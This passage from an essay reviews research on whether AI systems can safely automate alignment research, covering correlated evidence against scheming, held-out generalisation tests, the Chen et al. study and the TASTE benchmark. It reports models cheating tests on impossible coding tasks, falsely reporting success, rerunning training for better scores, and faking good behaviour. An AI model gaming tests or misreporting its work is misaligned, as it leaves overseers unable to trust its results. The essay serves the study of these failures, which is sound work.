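Combining many correct studies into one safety assessment can also lead to mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are treated as independent, together they reduce the chance to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the chance of scheming is about 5%. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely change that figure.

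In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed this substance carried light, until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon the idea. But a company that wrongly concludes that a powerful AI system is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

The same problem limits what developers can learn by holding out a kind of task. A developer might train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design new experiments that reveal dishonesty. The developer can't measure whether the skill carried over if nobody can tell whether the new experiments work. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want either a theory that reliably predicts when skills carry over or better ways for people to judge the real work, such as breaking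 it into parts that are easier to check.

The paper argues that things could go wrong but does not measure how often reviewers miss serious errors. It cites evidence that current models mislead users on hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. But people caught those errors, so they are only indirect evidence about errors that go unnoticed.

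Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments similar to Greenblatt's. One would give AI systems the notes and code from a research project completed after the systems' training data ends, then compare how the systems continue the project with what human researchers did. Another would use tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. Non-experts would supervise the AI systems, and the experts' grades would show what the non-experts missed. The main disagreement is about how much such results reveal about tasks where no expert can check the answer.

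### Can progress on easier research solve the problem?

Some researchers had offered more hopeful answers before the institute's paper. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) separates empirical research, which looks much like ordinary science, from conceptual research, which people can't test by experiment or check with formal methods. Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating empirical research because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. AI systems could then do a great deal of empirical research that helps people automate conceptual research safely.

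This would leave less work that nobody can check, but Bowkis and colleagues think empirical work also requires difficult judgements. A program can confirm that an experiment ran correctly, but someone still has to decide whether it tested the right thing.

Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) proposes training systems to form accurate beliefs on questions where graders have few preconceptions, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment. Developers would leave post-2020 research out of the training data and test whether the systems rediscover its key results. They could check the answers against the published research, but a commenter objected that the system must not be able to tell original research from problems that people already know how to evaluate. Removing enough knowledge to ensure this might severely impair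 its ability to do research.

In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), Clymer accepts that it may be impractical to test a system on tasks representative of years of work. The alternative is to test the system on the start of the work, then have AI systems build and supervise harder tests as the work progresses. Each step would be only slightly harder than the last. Clymer hopes that the systems would correct small errors before they accumulate, but doesn't know whether they would.

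Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that small steps don't help if the people judging the first one reward the wrong answers. In his example, a foundation mistakenly believes that advanced AI is decades away and runs an essay contest to find its own errors, but its judges keep giving the prize to essays that reassure them. An AI system trained on those decisions would learn to reassure them too. Clymer replied that people need only make sure the first systems aren't faking good behaviour, because those systems can then supervise their successors. But an honest system can still be wrong. Greenblatt commented on the same essay that developers also need evidence that a system will try hard to do good work on long tasks that people can't easily check.

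### Comparing AI researchers with human ones

In the more recent *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner respond to Bowkis and colleagues by choosing problems that benchmarks can measure. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in small models. For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers then tested the leading method on another benchmark that the agents had never seen.

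The held-out benchmark differed in scenarios, subject or format from those the agents worked on. For prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it processes, the agents improved scores on text tasks, while the held-out benchmark tested agents that use tools. For power seeking, the held-out tasks were new games from one of the same benchmarks, a much smaller change. The leading method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten faults. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

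Chen and colleagues also tested the models on new scenarios from Petri. This provided a separate check, because they had already used the held-out benchmark to choose which leading method to test further. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

For seven of the faults, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop them. The best AI method beat the best human idea every time. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each AI score was the best of about 150 attempts and therefore partly luck. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison. In 26 of the 1,601 attempts, the agents trained the same model again, hoping for a better score.

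The study is good evidence that AI researchers can make progress on faults people already know how to measure. It doesn't refute the argument about hard-to-judge work, because it excludes that work, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a task that is harder to judge, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Before discussing the proposals, experienced researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. To get a usable answer key, the team kept judgements that researchers were strongly confident in after discussion, and pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Estimated human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs was 77%.

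The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so its true accuracy could be close to chance. The filter also removed the pairs that divide experts, which may include many of the decisions that matter most. A future model that scored 77% would match experts where they agree, but the test would not show which side it should take on the pairs that divide them.

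No published procedure for comparing AI researchers with human ones appears to combine random sampling, searches by language models and adversarial subsets. Chen and colleagues come closest. They used unfamiliar benchmarks and invented scenarios, but they did not sample real research tasks or look for the kind of task most likely to reverse the result.

A company could combine the three methods by drawing random tasks from its safety team's recent projects and giving the same ones to human and AI researchers. Experts who don't know who did the work would grade it and record where they disagree. A language model could then look for features that distinguish the tasks the experts can grade from those they can't. The company could hold out the kind of gradable task that most resembles the ungradable ones and is least like the AI system's training, and report the gap on that kind separately.

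The company would also need to know how many errors its experts miss. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an AI agent to hide errors in research papers while another team tries to find them. If reviewers find only half of the planted errors, they probably miss many real ones too, although real errors may be easier or harder to spot. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends that several teams try to break any safety result and that everyone treat it as provisional until it survives those attempts.

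If the AI researchers do well on everything except strategic decisions, or nobody can test those decisions, the company does not have to defer to them on all of its work at once. Greenblatt suggests that people could keep making the strategic decisions for a while, though the company would then work more slowly than competitors that hand these decisions to AIs.
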